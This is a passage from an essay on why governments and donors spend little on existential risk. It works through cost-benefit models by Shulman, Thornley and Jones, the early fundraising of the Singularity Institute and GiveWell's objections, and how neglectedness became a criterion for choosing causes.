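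Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount at 7 per cent, as if all the costs fell at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefits to them alone exceed the package's cost. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

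The result depends almost entirely on how much the package reduces the risk. If the reduction is less than about 0.06 percentage points, the package fails the first version of the test. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, which they call a low bar. But they put the total risk for the decade at only 1.85 per cent, so the package has to remove about a twentieth of it. If the true risk is a tenth as high, the package has to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction. If it removes only a twentieth of that smaller risk, it passes on their more generous assumptions and fails on the cautious ones.

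Their argument about pandemics requires much less faith. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the biological part of the package costs slightly less than that. Someone who has never thought about human extinction could accept this calculation, but they would still have to believe that the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five.

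Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that cared about the distant future would not achieve much more, because the best measures against extinction already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and partly duplicate one another. If safer laboratories and sewage monitoring would each halve a 1 per cent risk, whichever comes first removes half a percentage point and the other only a quarter. The worked example followed the same halving curve, and much higher stakes justified only a moderately larger budget. The main exception is refuges, bunkers where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. They would save hardly anyone now alive, so people have almost no self-interested reason to build them. But if each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of future people, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

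Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion about AI with a more formal model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity during a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent, and many experts think advanced AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

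In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of it AI either kills everyone or does not, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. At the best level of spending,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life,

where *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, and the value of a life is a multiple of a year's consumption, about 180. The elasticity is the term that Parson found missing from Posner's rule. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 per cent.

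Jones then replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. In his baseline the risk is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also runs the model 10 million times with different ones. Optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent.

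These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on safety. In the baseline, removing all the avoidable risk is worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP to people now alive. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. With the full cost counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 42 cents in benefits, and the optimal amount to spend is zero.

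The conclusion can still hold despite this, because 1 per cent is a low estimate by the standards of the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, though the question was about the long run and not the next ten years. If the risk is 5 per cent and nothing else changes, the first dollar returns about $2, and the best level of spending is around 8 per cent of GDP a year, even with the cost counted in full.

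But it does make future generations matter more than Jones intended. In one variant he supposes that people also care about a future population as large as the present one, which triples the value of survival. That raises the return on the first dollar from 42 cents to about $1.25. So at a risk of 1 per cent, whether to spend anything on AI safety would depend on whether one cares about future people, the question Jones had hoped to avoid.

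Jones also differs widely from Shulman and Thornley in guessing how much spending would lower the risk. In Jones's baseline it takes about $28 trillion, a year's American GDP, to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower it by about 0.005 points, a benefit worth some $32 billion, far less than the package costs. Some difference is reasonable, since Jones considers only AI and most of Shulman and Thornley's money goes on pandemics. Still, neither guess rests on data about how far past spending has lowered these risks. The pandemic calculation is better evidence of underspending than either of these, because it at least starts from a disaster that has happened.

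### Politics and psychology

If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding between countries can't be the main explanation for low spending. A country that free-rides still pays for projects that benefit its own citizens enough to justify the cost, which is why the large country in the worked example spent $20 billion rather than nothing. Shulman and Thornley claim that the United States spends far less than the benefit to its own citizens would justify. Free riding would explain why nobody pays for projects beyond that level, such as their example of a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

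The rest of the underspending must have a cause within countries. Shulman and Thornley suggest that citizens free-ride on one another. Most people would benefit from a safer world, but a person who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, extends this argument to learning about the risks. A voter who spends a month studying engineered viruses will have almost no more influence on policy than before, so it is sensible not to bother, and politicians then have little to gain from raising the subject. Politicians also find it hard to win votes for successful prevention, because voters don't see the plague that was avoided.

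American spending after COVID-19 supports the political explanation. Voters had just lived through a pandemic, yet according to Shulman and Thornley, funding to prevent the next one rose very little. Congress considered $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention as part of a larger bill, but dropped it when that bill became the Inflation Reduction Act.

Leigh adds that, particularly in AI and biotechnology, companies can sell a more capable product, whereas much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and to people not yet born. The market therefore funds new dangers as well as failing to fund protection against them. If this is the main problem, more money for safety research is only one possible remedy. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the proceeds on safety, which would also make AI more expensive to develop.

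Psychologists and lawyers have looked for the cause in how people think about rare events. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which each fisherman has a reason to take too many fish and together they ruin the fishery. Societies can overcome such tragedies by learning from experience, but they have no such experience with rare catastrophes. The public usually worries more than experts do about dangers it has seen, but Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about these rare risks.

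Wiener regards the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, as the best reason to take precautions in advance. The response to COVID-19 complicates this, since there was plenty of experience to learn from and funding still did not follow. More spending does not always improve safety, because, as Wiener also warns, a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could presumably push one towards it.

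The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different bias, scope insensitivity, in a chapter for the 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Ćirković. People's concern tends to stay much the same as a problem gets bigger. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people think about human deaths in a similar way, a threat to 8 billion lives will not attract much more money than a threat to a few thousand.

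This may explain why budgets do not grow with the stakes, but it doesn't explain why they are small, since $80 is quite generous for 2,000 birds. Other biases push in the opposite direction. Parson notes that people tend to overestimate small risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and most existential risks fit that description. A psychological explanation therefore needs to account for why one bias outweighs the other.

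Inattention may be a better explanation. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. When the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, the figure was 50 per cent. That is a large effect for a prompt, and it suggests that many people have never thought about the matter and hold no firm opinion on it.

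### The case for doubt

All these explanations assume that governments ought to spend more. A sceptic can reply that low spending is a sensible response to weak evidence. The risk estimates for engineered pandemics and AI are judgments, often made by people who already work on the problem. Shulman and Thornley themselves mention an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. A finance minister could decline to spend billions based on such estimates without being biased or afraid of voters.

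The sceptic can also find support in Jones's model. Even before any correction, optimal spending in the model is zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if safety spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Matheny guessed that analysts might have left extinction out of their calculations because it seemed impossible, inevitable or beyond anyone's control. Any of these reasons, if true, would justify leaving it out.

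Doubt about the estimates is a weaker excuse for not spending when the possible return is high. A government that gave Shulman and Thornley's preferred figures only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and expected no benefit otherwise, could still expect benefits worth about twice what it spent. If it gave their cautious figures the same chance, it would expect benefits worth less than it spent. A sceptic therefore has to say how doubtful the estimates are, and whether the doubt is about the size of the danger or the usefulness of the remedies.

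Asteroids offer a partial test, because astronomers can use craters and known asteroids to estimate the danger. Reasonable doubt about the risk can't explain why the United States spent only $4 million on it in 2004. But the neglect did not last. When Parson wrote in 2007, nobody was developing a way to deflect an asteroid, but in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. One country paid most of the cost of protecting everybody, much as in the worked example. It may have helped that scientists could state the odds and engineers had something definite to build. Neither is true of AI so far.

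Either doubt or political neglect could explain small budgets for the more speculative risks, so the size of the budgets doesn't show which is responsible. It would help to know whether officials had ever considered these risks and rejected them. In late 2022 a US Senate committee approved a bill requiring the president to send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic risks, including experts' estimates of their likelihood. The senators would have had little reason to ask for one if a careful assessment had already existed.

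## The first appeals to donors and GiveWell's objections, 2000 to 2013

Governments that had never assessed these risks were unlikely to pay for research on them, so the first organisations in the field relied on private donors. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its name refers to the singularity, a hypothetical moment when machines become far more intelligent than people and start designing still better machines. Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher, and its main aim became "Friendly" AI, a superhumanly intelligent system whose goals are compatible with what people want. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

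The Singularity Institute was very small for most of its first decade. *SIAI* (2011), written by a reader of the institute's discussion site, Less Wrong, examines its tax filings for 2002 to 2009. The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Donations rose from 2006, and in 2007 three people gave $323,000: $125,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; $123,000 from Robert Zahra; and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. A few large donors supplied most of the income, though the reader had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts.

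Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed some staff in February 2011. Karnofsky (2011) reported that the organization spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and another researcher, Anna Salamon, $36,000. Some visiting fellows got a room, meals and $1,500 a month.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It had an easier start than the Singularity Institute, which had no university behind it and had to win over donors one at a time. Bostrom's institute was part of a new Oxford school funded by James Martin, a writer and computing consultant. Martin gave Oxford more than $100 million, but his gifts also supported institutes on many other subjects, so they don't show that the neglect of human extinction had persuaded him.

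### Appeals to neglect

In the summer of 2011, several donors promised to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to a total of $125,000. The Singularity Institute (2011) advertised the offer with a quotation from Thiel, who praised its work "on a shoestring budget". He also made the neglect argument in investment terms, saying that the key question for an investor was leverage: "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" But the appeal mostly listed past achievements, such as a conference, some book chapters and a better website, from which donors could not tell what another $100 would add.

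That December, Louie (2011) made a more careful claim about neglect in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. Louie wrote that new academic books on machine ethics and military-funded research on autonomous robots showed that the world was waking up to the problem. Louie added that this work dealt with limited uses of AI and left out the most important question, how to ensure that smarter-than-human AI benefits humanity. This claim is more informative than a count of papers, but it does not show that the Singularity Institute could answer the question.

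The Singularity Institute's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* addressed people interested in "optimal philanthropy", by which it meant getting the most expected benefit for humanity from each dollar. Donors with that aim would want an estimate of that benefit per dollar, and Salamon had already offered one.

### Eight lives per dollar

In October 2009, Salamon gave the closing talk at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. She wanted to show how much good people could do by roughly estimating what was at stake before deciding how to spend their time. The New Atlantis (2009) noted two of her inputs, a 7 per cent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected, though its reporter thought such estimates always had "a touch of the absurd". According to a transcript that a reader quoted under the summer appeal of 2011, she valued $100 of funding at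 "something like 800 lives", and half a day of someone's time at about the same.

The inputs and the result together fix how much difference each dollar has to make:

1. A 7 per cent chance of losing 7 billion lives is an expected loss of 490 million lives.
2. Eight hundred lives per $100 is 8 lives per dollar.
3. Dividing 8 by 490 million gives about 1 in 61 million, which is the share of the risk that each dollar must remove.

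If every dollar were that effective, $61 million would eliminate the risk from AI. The Singularity Institute's annual spending of $500,000 would remove about 0.8 per cent of that risk, and so have roughly a 1 in 1,750 chance of saving the world.

The result depends mainly on the share of the risk that each dollar removes. People knew the world's population, and most of those who took the danger seriously would have put the risk within a factor of ten or so of 7 per cent. Nobody had any data on how much a dollar of research would reduce it. The true share could have been a thousandth of Salamon's estimate, zero, or even negative if the research helped somebody build a dangerous system sooner.

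Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said that the bargain seemed robust and that a slower transition to advanced AI might make the figure ten times lower. Her estimate did leave a wide margin for error. Even if each dollar removed only a thousandth as much of the risk, a life would cost about $125, while GiveWell thought it reasonable to expect VillageReach, one of its top charities, to save lives for under $1,000 each. But that margin only helps if the estimate overstated the research's effect by a limited factor, and it doesn't help if the research achieves nothing.

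Supporters later disagreed about whether the figure in the talk applied to the Singularity Institute or to work on AI risk in general. Salamon applied it to the Singularity Institute when answering someone with $1,000 to give. She offered 8 lives per dollar as a very crude ballpark figure and said the organisation was very short of money. She eventually withdrew the estimate, including the claim that it was robust.

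Another estimate from Less Wrong, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, relied on neglect more openly. Its starting point is that the world spends so little on AI safety that diminishing returns have hardly begun, so each dollar can count as much as the last. The plan was to pay for 100 good papers on safety in the right journals and so persuade AI researchers to take it seriously. The reduction in risk per dollar is

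*A* × *R* / (100 × *C*),

where *A* is the risk from AI (10 per cent), *R* is the share of researchers whom the papers would convince (30 per cent) and *C* is the cost of a paper ($100,000). This comes to 3 in a billion. Multiplied by 7 billion people, it makes 21 lives per dollar, although the post gives "a little over two". A tenfold slip is easy to miss when nobody knows roughly what the answer ought to be.

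The formula makes the papers' effect look more certain than it was. It assumes that the danger falls in proportion to the number of careful researchers, which implies that $10 million would remove 30 per cent of it. But if one careless laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, convincing three researchers in ten might achieve very little. The result was so large that it made the writer "instantly suspicious of the model".

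### What would you do with more money?

GiveWell first published its view of the Singularity Institute in June 2010. It said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame many people laughed off discussion of them, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell, 2010).

The interview in February 2011 helps explain why. GiveWell routinely asked organisations about their room for more funding, its term for how much more money they could use well. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity, and the Singularity Institute's staff replied that they had no "immediate plans for more funding". They mentioned a proposed panel of experts to sort out the academic literature on subjects such as diet, which might or might not become part of the institute, and said they were considering better living and working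 quarters. They said a project to build Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork and did not yet have the team.

This answer seriously weakened the estimate of 8 lives per dollar. If the next dollar pays for nicer quarters, or is saved until the right team is found, the donor needs a different calculation. An organisation can be poor and still have little room for more funding because it has not decided what to do next or cannot find people to do it. This must be fairly common in a neglected field, since few people have trained for the work.

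In a reply under the *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser*, the Singularity Institute said that the staff member's answers in the interview had not represented its position well, and that it had since published a strategic plan and a list of projects that donors could support. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of having no plans, and sceptical readers in 2011 should probably have given it some weight, but it did not show how good the projects were. Another commenter complained that the list made donations look less valuable than they were, because its first item was to hold the Summit, which generally paid for itself.

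### Discounting a guess

Karnofsky also asked the staff about an argument he had heard from some of their supporters, that the project was worth funding even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. However little you believe the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims big enough to make paying look worthwhile. The staff agreed with him and said they did not use the argument. Salamon's calculation did not depend on it either, since a 1 in 1,750 chance is not infinitesimal, though whether anyone should believe such a figure was a more serious question.

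GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) argues that donors should give little weight to a high expected value estimate that has little evidence behind it. If one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's score. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would get about 3.97 stars and the second about 4.70. The less evidence there is for a high score, the closer the adjusted score stays to the average.

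GiveWell wanted donors to combine each estimate of a charity's value with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best combined figure is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread).

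Now suppose that the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that somebody estimates the value of a donation at *X* but could easily be wrong by the whole of *X*. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/*X*², so the combined figure is

(1 × 0 + *X* × 1/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 100 becomes about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a donor should expect less as a fundraiser promises more, and so should give nothing to Pascal's mugger.

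This result depends on assuming that the error grows as fast as the estimate and that the prior rules out extreme values almost completely, as a bell curve does. GiveWell mentions that the method also works with the logarithms of the values, which suits charities better if some are hundreds of times as good as others. In that version, an extremely high estimate shrinks a lot, but a higher estimate with the same margin of error still gives a higher answer.

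The conclusion drawn from Salamon's estimate of 8 lives per dollar depends heavily on the choice of prior. Suppose that charities typically differ from one another by a factor of ten, and that her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The estimate then gets a fifth of the weight and the prior gets the rest. If the prior centres on an excellent charity that saves a life for $1,000, the adjusted cost per life saved is about $165, and the donor should still give to the Singularity Institute. If the prior centres on an ordinary charity that needs $100,000 to save a life, the adjusted cost is about $6,600, and the donor should prefer the excellent charity. GiveWell admits that it is not clear which charities to compare with, so the method gives a good reason to distrust Salamon's estimate but cannot settle by itself where the money should go.

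GiveWell had more confidence in its informal objections than in the formula. It argued that if donors simply backed the highest estimate, charities would do best by announcing ambitious programmes and disclosing nothing about their progress. There would also be little reason to pay for a sceptical investigation, although claims of a huge benefit based on thin evidence most need one. GiveWell applied similar doubts to conventional aid, so it was not holding extinction to a special standard. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for that field.

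### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

By 2012 GiveWell had set up GiveWell Labs, a branch open to any kind of cause, so it could no longer say that the Singularity Institute was outside its scope. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) still declined to recommend the institute and explained why at length. The rest of GiveWell's staff agreed with his conclusion, but the specific arguments were his own.

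Karnofsky first argued that the research might do harm. The Singularity Institute hoped to work out in advance how to give a vastly powerful AI the right goals. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a system would end in disaster more than nine times out of ten, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred what he called tool AI, which would work out the best action and show it to the user, as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought advanced AI would most likely be a tool unless somebody chose otherwise, and that the Singularity Institute was encouraging people to build agents.

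He also put the chance that its idea of "Friendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless at over 90 per cent. These percentages are guesses too, and he conceded that he had no tight argument for the first. He was too optimistic about tools, since companies have since built many agents. But a donor could reject his percentages and still see the difficulty they raised for the neglect argument, which is that when few people work on a problem, each of them has more influence on it, including those who make it worse.

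Karnofsky's second group of complaints concerned the Singularity Institute as an organisation. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and its staff seemed to him to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. They also seemed to him more focused on writing posts for Less Wrong and teaching people to reason better, which had little obvious connection with AI. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky gave these problems more weight than he would have for a charity that hands out mosquito nets, because the institute was attempting something nobody had done before and donors had little to judge it by except its people.

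Karnofsky called the reduction of existential risk a relatively high-potential area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. But he wrote that donors who care about a cause should not support an organisation just because it is the only one working on that cause. He suggested that donors set on reducing existential risk put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for later gifts to charity, and include "existential risk" in its name. He expected that the incentive created by withholding the money would by itself do more for the Singularity Institute's mission than a donation would.

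The suggestion is clever because it turns a shortage of good organisations into a reason to start one. It also has a drawback that Karnofsky passes over rather quickly. People learn to do research in a new field partly by doing it badly for a while, and a young organisation without money can't hire the people who would improve its work. He did accept that the case for giving the organisation some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

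### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and thought its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In a comment under the published post, he added that the institute was going through comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favour.

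Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about tools. Yudkowsky had argued some years before that a system which only answers questions still needs goals, because it has to decide what to find out and how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not apply to software like Google Maps. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both published longer answers later in 2012. A reader of Muehlhauser's answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, pointed out that the Institute wanted to teach the public to reason better, so it could hardly raise money by methods that work best on people who reason badly.

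The larger donors kept giving after the critique. That winter the Singularity Institute (2012) announced that several of them would match gifts up to $115,000. It is less clear how much the neglect of the research had attracted them. Thiel's remark about leverage suggests that it mattered to him, though Karnofsky suspected that he gave because he liked the Summit or ambitious technology in general. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, seems to have had a different reason. According to the staff, he spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, and became a donor when he could not find one. That would have persuaded him that the danger was real, but not necessarily that his money would reduce it.

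In a written exchange between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, but acknowledged that their exact value was hard to assess. Karnofsky replied that this was "exactly my issue". Tallinn was willing to fund work whose value nobody could yet estimate, but GiveWell, which had to justify its recommendations to others, was not. By 2016 Karnofsky had come to see AI risk as one of the most important causes, and Open Philanthropy, which he then directed, made a grant to MIRI.

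## How neglect became a criterion for choosing causes, 2011 to 2016

On 8 September 2011, seven months after Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff, GiveWell announced the launch of GiveWell Labs, which would take about a quarter of its research time. Until then, GiveWell had recommended charities without knowing in advance how much money its recommendations would bring them. It explained at the launch that it had therefore needed charities that could use almost any sum well, which left few candidates. The announcement is still on Coefficient Giving's blog.

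### From room for more funding to neglectedness

In *GiveWell Labs*, dated 11 October, Karnofsky (2011) listed the qualities he wanted in a project. It should have a chance of going extremely well, or be very likely to do a respectable amount of good. It should have either people who inspired confidence or goals specific enough that a failure would be clear. It also had to have room for more funding, the only quality on the list that the others could not make up for.

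The meaning of "room for more funding" had shifted slightly. When GiveWell asked the Singularity Institute about its room for more funding, it wanted to know what the institute would do with more money. Karnofsky now applied the phrase to projects that would not happen without GiveWell's money. He was looking for good uses of "philanthropic funds that aren't already on the agendas of other funders". If a clinic could treat 10,000 more patients with another $1 million, and a large foundation is about to give it that money, the clinic has room for more funding in the older sense but not in Karnofsky's.

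Donors have reason to avoid a crowded field if somebody else would have funded the work anyway. A donor's gift then mainly frees that other funder's money, and so achieves whatever they do with it next. This is true even if the millionth dollar does as much good as the first, so the argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Diminishing returns matter even if no other funder changes plans because of the gift. Both considerations favour neglected work, which may be why people seldom separate them.

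GiveWell soon moved from projects to whole causes. By August 2012 the organisation that is now Coefficient Giving was saying that most major foundations picked broad causes, such as American education or the environment, almost entirely "from the heart", and became systematic only about strategy and grants. Cari Tuna co-founded Coefficient Giving with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with the research centre Stanford PACS, she recalls that most people advised the couple to focus on their passions, and that the advice didn't get them very far. A donor without a favourite cause needs some other way to choose, and the amount others spend on a cause is one of the few relevant facts the donor can look up.

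At first the usual term for this criterion was "crowdedness". 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (December 2013) used it alongside importance and tractability. 80,000 Hours also called it "room for more resources". Around 2014 GiveWell called tractability, importance and crowdedness its "three key criteria", but it did not multiply them together. It wrote that the most promising causes generally stood out on at least one of them.

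GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. By December, Cotton-Barratt (2014) was describing the test used by GiveWell and 80,000 Hours as one of scale, neglectedness and tractability in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, then brought the idea to general readers in *Doing Good Better* (2015), which includes "Is this area neglected?" among five questions for people who want to help others. 80,000 Hours had settled on scale, neglectedness and solvability by 2016. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three-factor framework for focus area selection* treats these as new names for the original factors.

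The criterion's definition changed more than its name. Under 80,000 Hours' 2013 definition, a cause was uncrowded if more resources would lead to more effective work. AI safety might have counted as crowded in early 2011, even though hardly anybody funded it, because the Singularity Institute had no immediate plans for more money. In the later version, neglectedness depends only on how many people or dollars already go into the problem. This is much easier to measure, but whether someone could use the next dollar well now has to be judged under solvability. Tuna makes the same distinction when she says that neglectedness alone doesn't make something worth funding.

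### The formula

80,000 Hours eventually combined the factors in an equation. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), which announced the revised version that February, explains that solvability had been a matter of qualitative scoring. It now meant the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. In full, the equation is

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

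The three fractions are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. That leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

The neglectedness fraction can be calculated without judgment. If a field already has *R* dollars, one more dollar increases its funding by 100/*R* per cent. That is 0.00001 per cent in a field with $10 million, and a hundredth of that in a field with $1 billion. Neglectedness is therefore inversely proportional to the resources already in use.

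For example, suppose solving a problem completely would be worth $100 billion, so each per cent is worth $1 billion. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve 0.01 per cent of the problem. If the field has $10 million, an extra dollar increases its resources by 0.00001 per cent and does $100 worth of good ($1 billion × 0.01 × 0.00001).

Because the terms cancel, the equation is true of any problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calls this bare version "assumption-free" and notes that, by itself, it gives no information about the prospects for future work. Nor does it show that a neglected problem is a better use of money than a crowded one.

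A reader who commented on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave the example of a drug that will cost $1 billion to develop, with progress proportional to spending. When the project has $1 million, doubling its funding pays for another 0.1 per cent of the work. When it has $10 million, doubling its funding pays for another 1 per cent. The project is then a tenth as neglected but ten times as solvable, so a dollar buys as much progress as before. The drop in neglectedness matters only if solvability stays roughly the same as funding grows, and nothing in the equation implies that it will.

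### Logarithmic returns

The most developed argument for expecting it comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt. In 2014 he was director of research at Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities. According to the organisation's *How valuable is medical research?*, he also worked on the Global Priorities Project, which studied how to compare causes. He wanted to know how to value work on a problem when nobody has much idea how hard the problem is.

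The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts such problems with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but whose cost people could estimate fairly well. Nobody could estimate the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor or a concrete description of human values that well. The paper assumes that work on each problem achieves nothing until total spending reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. People don't know the threshold, even to the nearest factor of ten.

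Someone that uncertain has little reason to think the threshold lies between $10 million and $100 million rather than between $100 million and $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests giving every tenfold range the same probability, within some plausible limits. If the lowest plausible cost is *x* and the highest is *y*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

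If a solution could cost between $1 million and $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, spending $10 million gives a 25 percent chance of finding it. Adding another 25 percentage points takes a further $90 million, the next 25 take $900 million, and the last 25 take $9 billion. Each doubling of total spending adds 7.5 percentage points. These logarithmic returns arise from ignorance about the problem, without any assumption that researchers pick the easiest tasks first.

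If expected progress is *k* ln(*R*), where *k* is a constant, then raising *R* by one dollar adds *k* ln(1 + 1/*R*). When *R* is large, this is almost exactly *k*/*R*, the derivative of *k* ln(*R*). A 1 per cent increase in resources brings the same progress at any level of spending, about *k* per cent of the problem. Solvability therefore stays fixed at *k*, and later dollars are less valuable than earlier ones only because neglectedness falls as spending rises.

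In the earlier example, *k* was 0.01, and a dollar in the $10 million field did $100 worth of good. If a second field has the same stakes and the same *k* but already has $1 billion in it, a dollar there does $100 billion × 0.01 / $1 billion = $1 worth of good, a hundredth as much. For a dollar to do as much good in the second field as in the first, either the stakes or *k* would have to be 100 times as large.

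Equal *k* is a strong assumption, because failure is evidence about how much a solution will cost. If people have spent $10 million on the problem above without success, they can rule out every threshold below that amount and spread the probability over the rest. If *z* is the total spent so far, *k* is then 1/ln(*y*/*z*), or about 0.14. If they have spent $1 billion without success, only one tenfold range remains and *k* is about 0.43. A dollar at the earlier stage is therefore worth about 33 times as much as one at the later stage, instead of the 100 times implied by equal *k*.

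Cotton-Barratt argues that differences in *k* are usually modest. If *p* is the probability that the problem will be solved by the time spending rises from its current total, *z*, to an upper limit, *y*, then *k* is roughly *p*/ln(*y*/*z*). Suppose one person thinks a solution might take up to 100 times the spending so far, and another thinks it might take up to 10,000 times. Their upper limits differ by a factor of 100, but the logarithms are 4.6 and 9.2, so for the same *p* their values of *k* differ only by a factor of two. Spending varies much more between fields. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending against factory farming at under $100 million, less than a thousandth of what goes to global health.

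If Cotton-Barratt is right, a donor learns far more from how much money a field has than from an expert's opinion of how hard the problem is, which is a surprising and convenient result. He notes two exceptions. A perpetual-motion machine is probably impossible, so *p* is tiny. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but it is clearly so far off that the next dollar has almost no chance of completing it. Critics of AI safety research in those years could have argued that either exception applied. In 2012 Karnofsky thought the idea of "Friendly" goals was more than 90 per cent likely to be irrelevant or meaningless. Accepting his estimate would divide *k* by at least ten for that line of research.

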